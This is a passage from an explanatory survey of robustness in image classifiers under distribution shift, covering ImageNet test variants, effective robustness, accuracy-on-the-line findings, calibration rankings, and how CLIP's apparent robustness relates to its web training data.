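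### Drawings, sketches and photographs taken to order

Other test sets contain images chosen for their appearance or setting. The workers who sorted the original ImageNet images were told to avoid drawings and paintings, so ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch consist largely of images those instructions excluded. ImageNet-Sketch covers all thousand ImageNet classes.

Crowd workers took new photographs for ObjectNet, rather than the images being found by searching. They were asked to photograph objects against specified backgrounds, at specified rotations and from specified viewpoints. These instructions counter photographers' habits, such as the one Torralba and Efros noticed in pictures of mugs. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Ali Borji criticized its labels, as Taori and colleagues mention, but still found a substantial drop in accuracy after allowing for the faults.

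Whether a method appears to improve robustness can depend on which of these sets researchers use. Taori and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, the combination that did best on ImageNet-C in Mintun and colleagues' comparison. The model's effective robustness was 10.2 points on ImageNet-R and −0.1 points on ImageNetV2.

Some of this difference arises because networks lose far more accuracy on renditions than on ImageNetV2, and so have more to regain. The training method also alters the colours and textures of photographs, which probably helps with paintings but not with ordinary photographs that people find slightly harder to recognise. Networks trained on extra data showed a similar contrast. Their effective robustness reached 29.1 points on ImageNet-R, but no more than about 2 points on ImageNetV2 among the more accurate ones. Taori and colleagues point out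 that the extra data may have included renditions.

### Tests that cover only some of the classes

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have 200 classes each, but a standard ImageNet network classifies images into 1,000. Researchers therefore need a baseline with the same classes before they calculate a drop in accuracy. Taori and colleagues use only the original test images from the matching classes. If the baseline covered all 1,000 classes and the 200 included few of ImageNet's hard-to-separate dog breeds, the baseline would be too low and the drop would look too small.

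Researchers also have to decide whether the network may still answer with one of the other 800 classes. They can rule this out by discarding those 800 logits before the softmax. If S is the set of remaining classes, the new probability of class k is

$$p'_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_{j\in S}p_j}$$

Restricting a network's predictions to the 200 classes in the test set can't lower its accuracy. If the correct class had the highest probability among all 1,000 classes, it still does among the 200. If a class outside the 200 had the highest probability, the prediction was already wrong, and excluding that class may correct it.

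Discarding the classes that a test set doesn't list can raise or lower a network's confidence, but never lowers it when the network had already chosen a listed class. Suppose a network gives a painting a probability of 0.70 for an unlisted class, 0.26 for the correct class and 0.04 for another listed class. Discarding the unlisted class replaces a wrong answer at confidence 0.70 with a correct one at 0.26/0.30 = 0.87. If the network gives another painting 0.50 for a wrong listed class, 0.10 for the correct class and 0.40 for unlisted classes, its answer stays wrong but its confidence rises to 0.50/0.60 = 0.83.

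| Classes allowed | Accuracy on the two paintings | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The 200 in the test | 50% | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The restriction makes the network look better calibrated in this example, but would make it look worse calibrated if more paintings were like the second one. Which effect occurs depends on how often the network's errors fall outside the list.

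For ordinary photographs, discarding the unlisted classes is correct. If all of a network's probabilities are correct for the thousand classes, the formula gives the correct probabilities for photographs known to belong to the 200. Without the restriction, such a network would be underconfident whenever it chose a listed class and always wrong when it chose an unlisted one. The formula may not give correct probabilities for paintings and filtered photographs, because the original probabilities may already be wrong. Two papers can correctly report different accuracies and ECEs for the same network on the same 200-class test set if only one of them discards the unlisted classes.

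## Whether rankings carry over from one dataset to another

People usually use a benchmark to choose between networks, so the scores can change on new data as long as the order stays the same. On the threshold 0.7 version of ImageNetV2, the 13 networks that Recht and colleagues ranked highest by top-5 accuracy on the original images each lost between 0.5 and 1.0 points, but none moved by more than one place. The top network on the original test scored a tenth of a point below the best network on the new one.

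ImageNetV2 closely resembles the original ImageNet test set, so it is an easy test of whether model rankings carry over. Rankings are less likely to hold on datasets that differ more from the original, and the ranking by calibration can change even when the ranking by accuracy does not.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness ρ of a network f, its shifted accuracy beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts, as

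$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\bigr)$$

where acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of a network with original accuracy x. They find β by fitting a straight line to networks that had no special robustness training, with both accuracies on a logit scale:

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)}=m\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}+c$$

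The logit of an accuracy is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Suppose m = 1 and c = −ln 2, so the shift halves the odds. A network with 80% accuracy has odds of 4:1, which fall to 2:1, so the line predicts 66.7% accuracy after the shift. The table applies this invented line to two hypothetical networks that Taori and colleagues use to explain the measure.

| Network | Original accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
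|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 66.7% | +8.3 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 81.8% | −5.8 points |

B is still the better choice for classifying the shifted images, because it is a point more accurate on them. A is more interesting to a researcher, because whatever made it robust might also help a more accurate network. The table also shows why the plain drop in accuracy is a poor measure of robustness. The line predicts a drop of 13.3 points for a network at 80% accuracy and 8.2 points for one at 90%, so a very accurate network can have a small drop without being unusually robust.

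A method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both the original and shifted test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same network without the method. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a test made from runs of video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

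### What 204 networks showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 trained networks under 213 conditions. They fitted lines relating shifted accuracy to standard accuracy across 78 standard networks, and the fit was close on most natural-shift test sets. The share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for (r²) was 1.00 (rounded) on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on both ObjectNet and single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 on single frames from YTBB-Robust, whose classes match ImageNet's less well.

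A high r² across many networks doesn't mean that close competitors will keep their order. If the networks' shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, networks typically fall 8 × √0.05 = 1.8 points from the line when r² is 0.95, and 3.3 points when it is 0.83. The line is a good guide to whether a 2019 network will beat AlexNet, but two recent networks a point apart on ImageNet could easily swap places on either test set.

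Most methods intended to improve robustness left networks on or near the line for new photographs. The main exceptions were some networks trained on much larger datasets. Cutting the ImageNet training set to between a half and a thirty-second of its size lowered networks' accuracy on both test sets but did not move them off the ImageNetV2 line.

Taori and colleagues tested whether effective robustness to artificial changes correlates with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Across the non-standard networks, the correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounts for only about 6% of the variance in robustness on ImageNetV2. Several networks had gained a lot on corrupted images but little or nothing on the new photographs in ImageNetV2.

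This result is compatible with studies in which accuracy on corrupted images predicts accuracy on natural ones, because both usually rise with accuracy on clean images. After controlling for clean accuracy, little of the relation remains. Sampling error probably weakens the correlation somewhat, since effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was mostly within a couple of points of zero and the margin of error for one network on 10,000 images is about 0.8 points. Even so, any large gains on new photographs from training on corruptions would have been visible.

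The average over all corruptions also hides differences between them. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur correlated with natural robustness more strongly than robustness to most other corruptions did. But networks trained on either of these corruptions did not have substantial effective robustness on new photographs, so training on a corruption may not improve natural robustness even when robustness to that corruption predicts it.

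### The line on other datasets, and where it fails

All of those results concern networks that classify ImageNet's categories. In *Accuracy on the Line*, John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues looked for the same pattern more widely, using more than 3,000 trained models that included old methods such as nearest neighbours and logistic regression as well as neural networks. They used the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. Its shape is nearly the same as the logit's.

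| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | new cameras, pretrained networks | 66 | 0.881 |
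| Wildlife cameras | new cameras, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing a network's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line. Networks trained on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10 were on the same line.

Miller and colleagues also report exceptions, including Camelyon17, a dataset of breast-tissue slides from several hospitals. Among networks with 95% accuracy on slides from the hospitals they were trained on, accuracy on a new hospital's slides ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each network over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Another exception is Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, where the linear fit has an R² of only 0.44. For every corruption, the linear fit was closer on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues do not explain why. Ordinary accuracy would therefore seem a much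 weaker predictor of robustness to a researcher who studied noise only on CIFAR-10 than to one who studied it on ImageNet.

They propose a simple model of why lines appear at all. Two classes form round clouds of points with centres at μ and −μ and spread σ, and a linear classifier has weights w. The shift multiplies the centres by a, moves them by a distance b in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by g. The accuracies then satisfy

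$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)=\frac{a}{g}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)+\frac{b}{g\sigma}\cos(w,\Delta)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit. The first term is a straight line, and it is the same for every classifier. The second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. Two unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular. With the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image, the cosine is typically around 0.02, so the second term nearly vanishes. If a/g is 0.7, classifiers with 84% and 98% accuracy fall to 76% and 92%, and their order is safe.

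Real images don't form round clouds, and Miller and colleagues offer this only as a candidate theory, but it passed one test. The theory implies that the linear fit should fail if the shift changes the pattern of variation in the data. Ordinary noise does this by disturbing every pixel independently. When the researchers instead used noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR images, the R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

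### A feature that helps in training and misleads later

The model rests on the assumption that the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. The following example drops that assumption. A network has to tell cows from camels. In the training photographs, the background (grass or sand) indicates the right animal 95% of the time, and the animal's shape, as well as these networks can detect it, does so 85% of the time. The table compares three networks on in-distribution photographs and on two shifted sets, in which the background is right 90% and 30% of the time.

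| What the network uses | In-distribution | Background right 90% of the time | Background right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Shape for half the images, background for the rest | 90% | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Background only | 95% | 90% | 30% |

The ranking carries over unchanged under the mild shift, with the network that ignores the animal in first place, but it reverses under the severe shift. The ranking depends on whether the background remains more reliable than the shape after the shift. A test set can make the background considerably less reliable and still leave it more reliable than the shape.

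The correlation also depends on how the tested networks differ from each other. If they all used the background for half the images and differed only in how well they recognised shapes, raising accuracy on shapes from 85% to 95% would add five points on all three test sets. The researcher would then see a rising line even under the severe shift.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed cases where out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy falls as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rises. They took ten networks that the makers of the Camelyon17 benchmark had trained with different random seeds, froze all but the last layer of each, and retrained that layer for one to ten epochs from ten random starts, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all of the ten networks, higher accuracy on the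 hospitals seen in training went with lower accuracy on the new hospital, although the ID accuracies covered only a narrow range.

To get a wider range of classifiers, the researchers trained 24 last layers at a time, with a penalty for relying on the same features. As these classifiers fitted the familiar hospitals more closely, accuracy on the new hospital seemed to climb to a peak and then decline. The decline was obvious in the results, alongside the earlier rise.

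When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs, pooling all ten networks, the falling pattern disappeared. The remaining points formed a vertical strip, with similar accuracy on the familiar hospitals and very different accuracy on the new one. Florian Wenzel and colleagues had found the same strip in a large study and reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Researchers commonly train every network for a fixed time or keep whichever version scores best on in-distribution validation images. In both cases, they discard the networks that could have shown a trade-off before measuring robustness.

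The point about selection holds even if one doubts the rest of the evidence. The clearest falling pattern comes from classifiers that were trained in an unusual way and that few people would deploy. However, Teney and colleagues also applied standard training methods to five other datasets and found inverse correlations on four, to varying degrees. One was waterbirds, which pairs birds with misleading backgrounds, much like the cow and camel example. They concede that they don't know how common the problem is. They also mention methods that use extra knowledge of the task and exceed their best results on both the familiar and the new hospital, so the trade-off is not a fixed limit.

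Teney and colleagues disagree with Miller and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Both groups found that Camelyon17 departs from the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Teney and colleagues also agree that in-distribution accuracy is a good guide to out-of-distribution accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, which they class among the smallest shifts. They object to assuming the same of a new dataset without checking.

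### Whether a test set with a line tests the right thing

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the rising line appears because the test sets lack the kind of shift that would make misleading features harmful, as with the mildly shifted set of cows and camels. Researchers had taken the line as a sign that such features do little harm in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on misleading features, and show that the line disappears when these conditions hold.

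Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that in most of the commonly used datasets checked, which came from the DomainBed and WILDS collections, models that are more accurate on the original data also tend to be more accurate on the shifted data. This ranking may not carry over to data where a shortcut the models learned no longer works. In the article's example, a network was trained to find collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many patients in the training data already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the network learned to look for the tube. It would still score well on a second test set from hospitals that also X-ray patients after inserting the tube, but it may miss the disease in patients who haven't been diagnosed yet and so have no tube.

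Whether a test set is misspecified depends on what people use it for. Plotted against ImageNet accuracy, networks' accuracy on ImageNetV2 falls on an almost perfect line, which makes ImageNetV2 a poor test of reliance on misleading backgrounds. The line is therefore not evidence that a network has learned to recognise animals rather than the grass around them. ImageNetV2 is still a reasonable test of how networks rank on another batch of web photographs, which is what its makers set out to measure.

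Stanford HAI reports a recommendation to prefer test sets without a positive correlation between models' accuracy on the original data and on the shifted data. The conditions for a good test imply that this correlation is absent, but its absence alone does not show that a test is good. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. A plausible reason is that a network has to use irrelevant details to memorise wrongly labelled images, which may do little harm until a shift changes those details. A negative correlation could therefore be a sign of bad training labels. It is safer to identify the misleading feature first and then build or find a test set in which it no longer predicts the label. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for events that changed the data from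 outside, such as a pandemic.

Accuracy on a shifted test set can also rise with in-distribution accuracy overall while falling on some of the images. Suppose network A has 80% in-distribution accuracy, network B has 90%, and the shifted test set has 1,000 images of two kinds.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 450 images where the usual cues work | 315 correct (70%) | 405 correct (90%) |
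| 550 images where the usual cues mislead | 330 correct (60%) | 275 correct (50%) |
| All 1,000 | 64.5% | 68.0% |

One model can be more accurate than another on a whole test set and still be worse on more than half of its images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used shifted test sets for groups of images on which higher in-distribution accuracy predicted lower accuracy. They found such groups, some of which made up more than half of the test set.

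Two networks never make exactly the same mistakes, so a search of this kind will turn up some images by chance in any large test set. The result is more convincing because the images in each group had something recognisable in common. A hospital or car maker that knows which kind of image it will encounter should therefore check the ranking on that kind, even if the overall ranking looks stable.

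### When the networks learn the new dataset

So far the networks stayed the same and only the test images changed. Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt made ImageNot to test whether the designs that performed best on ImageNet would also have done so if the field had developed around another dataset. As *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes it, they took six well-known methods that had each improved results on ImageNet and trained them on ImageNot, whose images come from a different distribution. The methods brought similar gains there, and their ranking was stable even though the accuracies changed greatly.

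Six landmark methods kept their order when the dataset changed, which is good evidence that a decade of progress on ImageNet was not an accident of its particular photographs. The test is coarse, though, because the methods are far apart in accuracy. It is weak evidence about whether the ranking of two networks from the same year would carry over.

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) evaluated networks pretrained on ImageNet on six datasets collected to solve practical problems, such as identifying animals from camera traps or classifying satellite images. On several of the six, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. The networks' ImageNet accuracies ranged from 57% to 83%, so it is unlikely that they were too similar to rank. For some tasks, changing the data augmentation helped even though changing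 the architecture did not.

The two results are compatible because the experiments differ in at least two ways. ImageNot measures how well a design learns from a new dataset when trained on it, while Fang and colleagues measure how useful a network's ImageNet training is for another task. ImageNot was also made for comparing methods, as an alternative to ImageNet, whereas the six practical datasets were made for other purposes. No published comparison separates these two differences, but training the six ImageNot methods from scratch on camera-trap and satellite images would be one way to do it.

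The kind of image seems to matter a lot. In 2019 Kornblith and other colleagues fine-tuned 16 ImageNet networks on other classification tasks, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that accuracy on the new task rose steadily with accuracy on ImageNet. The later study, which shares an author and also starts from ImageNet networks, reached a different answer mainly because it used data that had not been scraped from the web to serve as benchmarks. *LOVM* (2023), which tests whether a written description of a dataset is enough to predict how well models that combine images and text will do on it, similarly found that ranking the models by ImageNet accuracy, which gives the same order for every dataset, failed to capture how the true order changed from one dataset to the next.

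### Whether the best-calibrated networks stay the best

The most encouraging calibration results come from Minderer and colleagues, who measured 180 models from 16 families. They compared calibration on the ordinary ImageNet validation images with that on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The models that were best calibrated on the validation images were also best calibrated on a range of the shifted sets. In some recent families, calibration worsened so slowly under shift that Minderer and colleagues think the loss of accuracy probably matters more in practice.

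Within the same family, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images but better calibrated on shifted images. More accurate networks also tended to be better calibrated under shift, which suggests that accuracy is part of the reason. Overconfidence can't exceed the error rate, so a small network that gets half of the shifted images wrong could be overconfident by up to 50 percentage points, and a larger one that gets a quarter wrong by at most 25. Measured calibration errors are usually well below this limit, so the limit can't be the full explanation.

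The small network that is best calibrated on the ordinary validation set could therefore be worse calibrated than the alternatives on shifted images. Minderer and colleagues conclude from their results that designing networks for in-distribution performance will probably also help under shift. This advice holds better for choosing between families of networks than for choosing a size within a family.

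Ovadia and colleagues had reported that improvements in calibration on ordinary data often don't carry over to shifted data, which seems to contradict what Minderer and colleagues found. But Ovadia and colleagues compared methods for training or correcting much the same network, while Minderer and colleagues compared different networks. Both findings can be right, as some invented ECE values show.

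| | Ordinary images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Network B | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Network B with temperature scaling | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Ensemble of several copies of B | 0.03 | 0.09 |

A is better calibrated than B on both ordinary and shifted images, as in the comparison of families. Among the versions of B, the temperature-scaled one is best on ordinary images and the ensemble is best on shifted ones. If only B is corrected, it looks better than A on ordinary images but is much worse on shifted ones, so a comparison between networks is fair only if all of them have had the same correction.

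The result for families may not extend beyond ImageNet's classes, which all four shifted test sets use. ImageNet-A was also filtered using a ResNet-50, which probably puts BiT and other families built on residual networks at a disadvantage against vision transformers. ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C do not have this problem.

The ranking also looks much less stable when networks are retrained on each dataset. In the benchmark study by Tao, Zhu and colleagues, rankings of designs by ECE agreed little even between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. That study used small, similar networks, so its results are not directly comparable with ImageNot's results for six landmark methods. Still, there is evidence that accuracy rankings can survive retraining on a new dataset, while the best available evidence suggests that calibration rankings do not. Good calibration on ImageNet is some evidence that a downloaded network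 will be well calibrated on other versions of ImageNet, but anyone who trains the same design on their own images should measure calibration again.

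## When pretraining data already contains the shifted images

The black-and-white drawings in ImageNet-Sketch are a large distribution shift for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but a network trained on hundreds of millions of web images has probably seen plenty of sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) counted how many test images have a near-duplicate in ImageNet's training set and how many have one in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web images and their accompanying text.

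| Test set | Near-duplicate in ImageNet's training set | Near-duplicate in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 2.67% | 0.14% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.04% | 3.1% |

LAION contains more of the "shifted" sketch test set than of the "in-distribution" test set, both as duplicates and as images that broadly resemble the test images. Any claim that a network trained on LAION is robust to sketches therefore requires a check of its training data. The most famous claim of robustness to sketches concerns CLIP.

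### CLIP and its robustness

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. It has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images from the web, using a contrastive loss that is low when an image's vector is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions.

To classify an image, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. This is called zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes. The probability of class i is

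$$p_i=\frac{e^{\tau s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

where s_i is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, a number from −1 to 1. The multiplier τ does the job of 1/T in temperature scaling. It has to be large, because the similarities for different classes are often close together. With two classes at 0.30 and 0.27, τ = 1 gives the first a probability of 0.51, and τ = 100 gives it 0.95.

CLIP's accuracy held up far better under natural shifts than any earlier model's. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet networks lose 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, while the original CLIP models lost 6. The gap is much wider on ImageNet-Sketch, where an ImageNet network with 68% accuracy on the validation images would typically score about 14%, but a mid-sized CLIP model with 63%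 validation accuracy scores 42%.

### Testing the possible causes one at a time

CLIP differed from earlier networks in many ways that could explain its robustness. Fang and colleagues considered five: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. The number of images was already an unlikely explanation, because networks trained on random subsets of ImageNet stay on the usual line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy.

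To isolate the effect of captions, they built a set of images with both captions and class labels. They traced ImageNet's training photographs back to Flickr and recovered the original title, description and tags for 463,622 of them. This text includes the correct class name for 94% of the images. They then trained a CLIP model on the images and captions, and an ordinary classifier on the same images and their labels, using the same image network for both. The two models had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the CLIP model from OpenAI's trained text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

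In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues trained a model without captions on YFCC-15M, a dataset of 14.8 million Flickr images with English text. CLIP training on this dataset does produce robust models. They started from a network trained on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted sets |
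|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then ordinary classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second network never processed a sentence, yet its effective robustness was close to CLIP's. Prompts and the contrastive loss also contributed little to robustness. Over a hundred combinations of prompts changed effective robustness no more than mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses would, and networks trained on ImageNet with three other contrastive methods had hardly any effective robustness. That left the training distribution as the main explanation, and Fang and colleagues concluded that captions help only by making it easy to collect varied images.

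The experiments are well designed, but the networks are weak. The CLIP model trained on ImageNet captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches. At accuracies this low, a real difference in robustness would be hard to see. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, found that which training method is more robust depends on the dataset. When they assigned labels by searching captions for class names, ordinary classifiers were sometimes more robust than CLIP-style models if both were trained on LAION images, but always less robust if both were trained on YFCC.

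The YFCC result seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, who found that CLIP and a classifier were nearly equally robust on that dataset. One likely reason is that their classifier had first learned from all 14.8 million images without labels, so it had seen every image that CLIP had. Still, a researcher who used only LAION and another who used only YFCC could have reached opposite conclusions about whether caption training makes a network more robust.

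Feuer and colleagues also showed how much the choice of images matters within one source. They trained CLIP-style models on about two million YFCC images, chosen either at random or because the caption contained a class name. Choosing by caption raised ImageNet accuracy from 11.9% to 16.7% and average accuracy on the shifted sets from 5.4% to 10.8%.

### Removing the images that resemble the test

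The training distribution might help because a network trained on LAION learns to recognise objects in any style, or just because LAION already contains images like those in the test set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues first showed that resemblance to the training images matters. Their CLIP model correctly classified 69% of the ImageNet-Sketch images that had a duplicate in the training data, and 35% of those without a similar counterpart.

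They then removed the advantage that LAION has over ImageNet. They measured the similarity s of two images by comparing their vectors in a trained CLIP model, and started from a version of LAION without internal duplicates (about 200 million images), to which they added ImageNet's training set. For each test image t, they deleted every LAION image x that was closer to it than its nearest ImageNet training image:

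$$\text{delete } x \text{ if } s(t,x)>\max_{x'\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t,x') \text{ for any test image } t$$

Each reduced dataset is much larger than ImageNet but contains no closer match to any test image than ImageNet does. A new CLIP model was trained on each one.

| Images removed | Number | ImageNet validation | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 59.7% | 44.0% |
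| Too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 59.5% | 44.1% |
| Too close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 59.6% | 45.1% |
| Too close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 58.6% | 44.4% |

Accuracy on sketches fell by 5.4 points, but an ImageNet network with the same validation accuracy would score about 14%, so the model kept 30 points of effective robustness. Close matches therefore account for only around 15% of its original advantage on sketches, and almost none of its advantage on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs.

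Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that CLIP trained on only the 100 million LAION images closest to the six test sets did about as well on those tests as CLIP trained on twice as many images. Someone who selects training data by its resemblance to benchmarks could present this as efficient filtering, but part of the benefit comes from tuning the data to the tests.

### Removing a whole style

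The deletion rule removes a sketch of a dog from the training data if the test set contains a very similar one. It leaves sketches of other things, and of dogs drawn differently, so the model could still learn what sketches look like. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) calls this domain contamination and removes all images in that style.

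They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They based the distinction on texture, since drawings and paintings usually simplify the fine texture that a photograph keeps. They then sorted all of LAION with a classifier trained on these labels, set strictly enough that 98% of the validation images it classified as natural were natural.

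| Training set | Images | Certainly renditions | Probably renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| LAION without duplicates | 200 million | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| The same, after the 2023 deletions | 187 million | 6.4% | 11.8% |

("Certainly" refers to the strict setting and "probably" to the ordinary one.) The last row helps explain the results. After the earlier experiment removed everything close to the test sets, the training data still held about 12 million drawings, paintings and similar images, roughly nine times the total number of images in ImageNet.

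Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP on LAION-Natural, the 57 million images that the strict classifier labeled natural. This model did significantly worse on renditions, and they conclude that much of CLIP's apparent robustness to renditions came from training on them. The true effect may be larger than they measured, because close to three million of the 57 million images may not be purely natural. That estimate is based on a separate test, where the classifier's precision for natural images was 95%.

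The two experiments are more consistent than their abstracts suggest. CLIP can recognise a test sketch without having trained on a near-copy, so it must be combining what it learned about sketches in general with what it learned about the object. It loses much of this ability when sketches are removed from its training data. This generalisation is still useful, but it is narrower than recognising objects in a style absent from the training data, which is what ImageNet-Sketch measures in a network trained on photographs. The finding also fits the conclusion of Fang and colleagues, since the "diverse distribution" they credited includes the test styles.

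In several standard test sets, including ImageNet-R, at least 5% of the images belong to the opposite style, so even a network trained on ImageNet is tested on some ordinary photographs when the test is meant to cover renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed these images before testing.

None of this explains CLIP's smaller performance drop on ImageNetV2. The ImageNetV2 images are photographs, LAION resembles them no more closely than ImageNet does, and deleting the close matches from LAION did not change the result.

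### Training sets compared under control

Two later studies build datasets of similar size from different sources and train the same networks on each. *SELECT* (Feuer, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares ImageNet with five substitutes covering the same classes. Two come from LAION, one found by searching for images that resemble ImageNet's and the other by searching for the class names. One comes from OpenImages, a human-labelled collection, and two contain images generated by Stable Diffusion. The natural-shift average covers ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

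| Training set | Images | ImageNet validation | Natural shifts | Synthetic shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 33.4% | 23.0% |
| LAION, by similar image | 0.8 million | 59.6% | 23.2% | 12.5% |
| LAION, by class name | 1.0 million | 55.7% | 26.0% | 13.3% |
| OpenImages | 1.2 million | 42.3% | 21.8% | 9.4% |
| Generated from ImageNet images | 1.2 million | 25.2% | 11.4% | 4.8% |
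| Generated from class names | 1.2 million | 23.7% | 10.1% | 3.3% |

Training on web images does not automatically make a model more robust, since training on ImageNet gives the highest accuracy in every column. The LAION set collected by searching for similar images gives accuracy 3.9 points higher on the validation images than the set collected by searching for class names, but 2.8 points lower on natural shifts. Feuer and colleagues suggest that searching for a name such as "polar bear" returns a wider range of pictures than searching from existing photographs. Some of those pictures may well be drawings, which would help on two of the five tests.

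The OpenImages set is hard to judge because its classes are so unequal in size, and most have fewer than 500 images. *SELECT* addresses this with a further experiment that replaces 28% of the photographs in a 1.3-million-image ImageNet training set with OpenImages ones, while keeping the classes balanced. This cut validation accuracy from 74.5% to 69.1% but raised average accuracy under shift from 30.7% to 31.8%. With 100 classes, a similar mixture lowered validation accuracy by 2.8 points and raised accuracy under shift by 2.5. Because the number of images and the balance of classes barely changed, this is some of the cleanest evidence that the source of the images affects robustness separately from accuracy.

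Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, asked how much data robustness requires. They collected labelled and captioned images of 100 ImageNet classes from ImageNet, OpenImages, LAION and YFCC. A ResNet-50 trained as an ordinary classifier on 2.4 million of these was about as robust on the 100 classes as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million images. The table shows some of their other ResNet-50 results, with shifted accuracy averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

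| Training data | Approximate number of images | Validation | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the 100 classes | 120,000 | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| Four sources, the 100 classes | 1.2 million | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 12 million | 93.9% | 53.8% |

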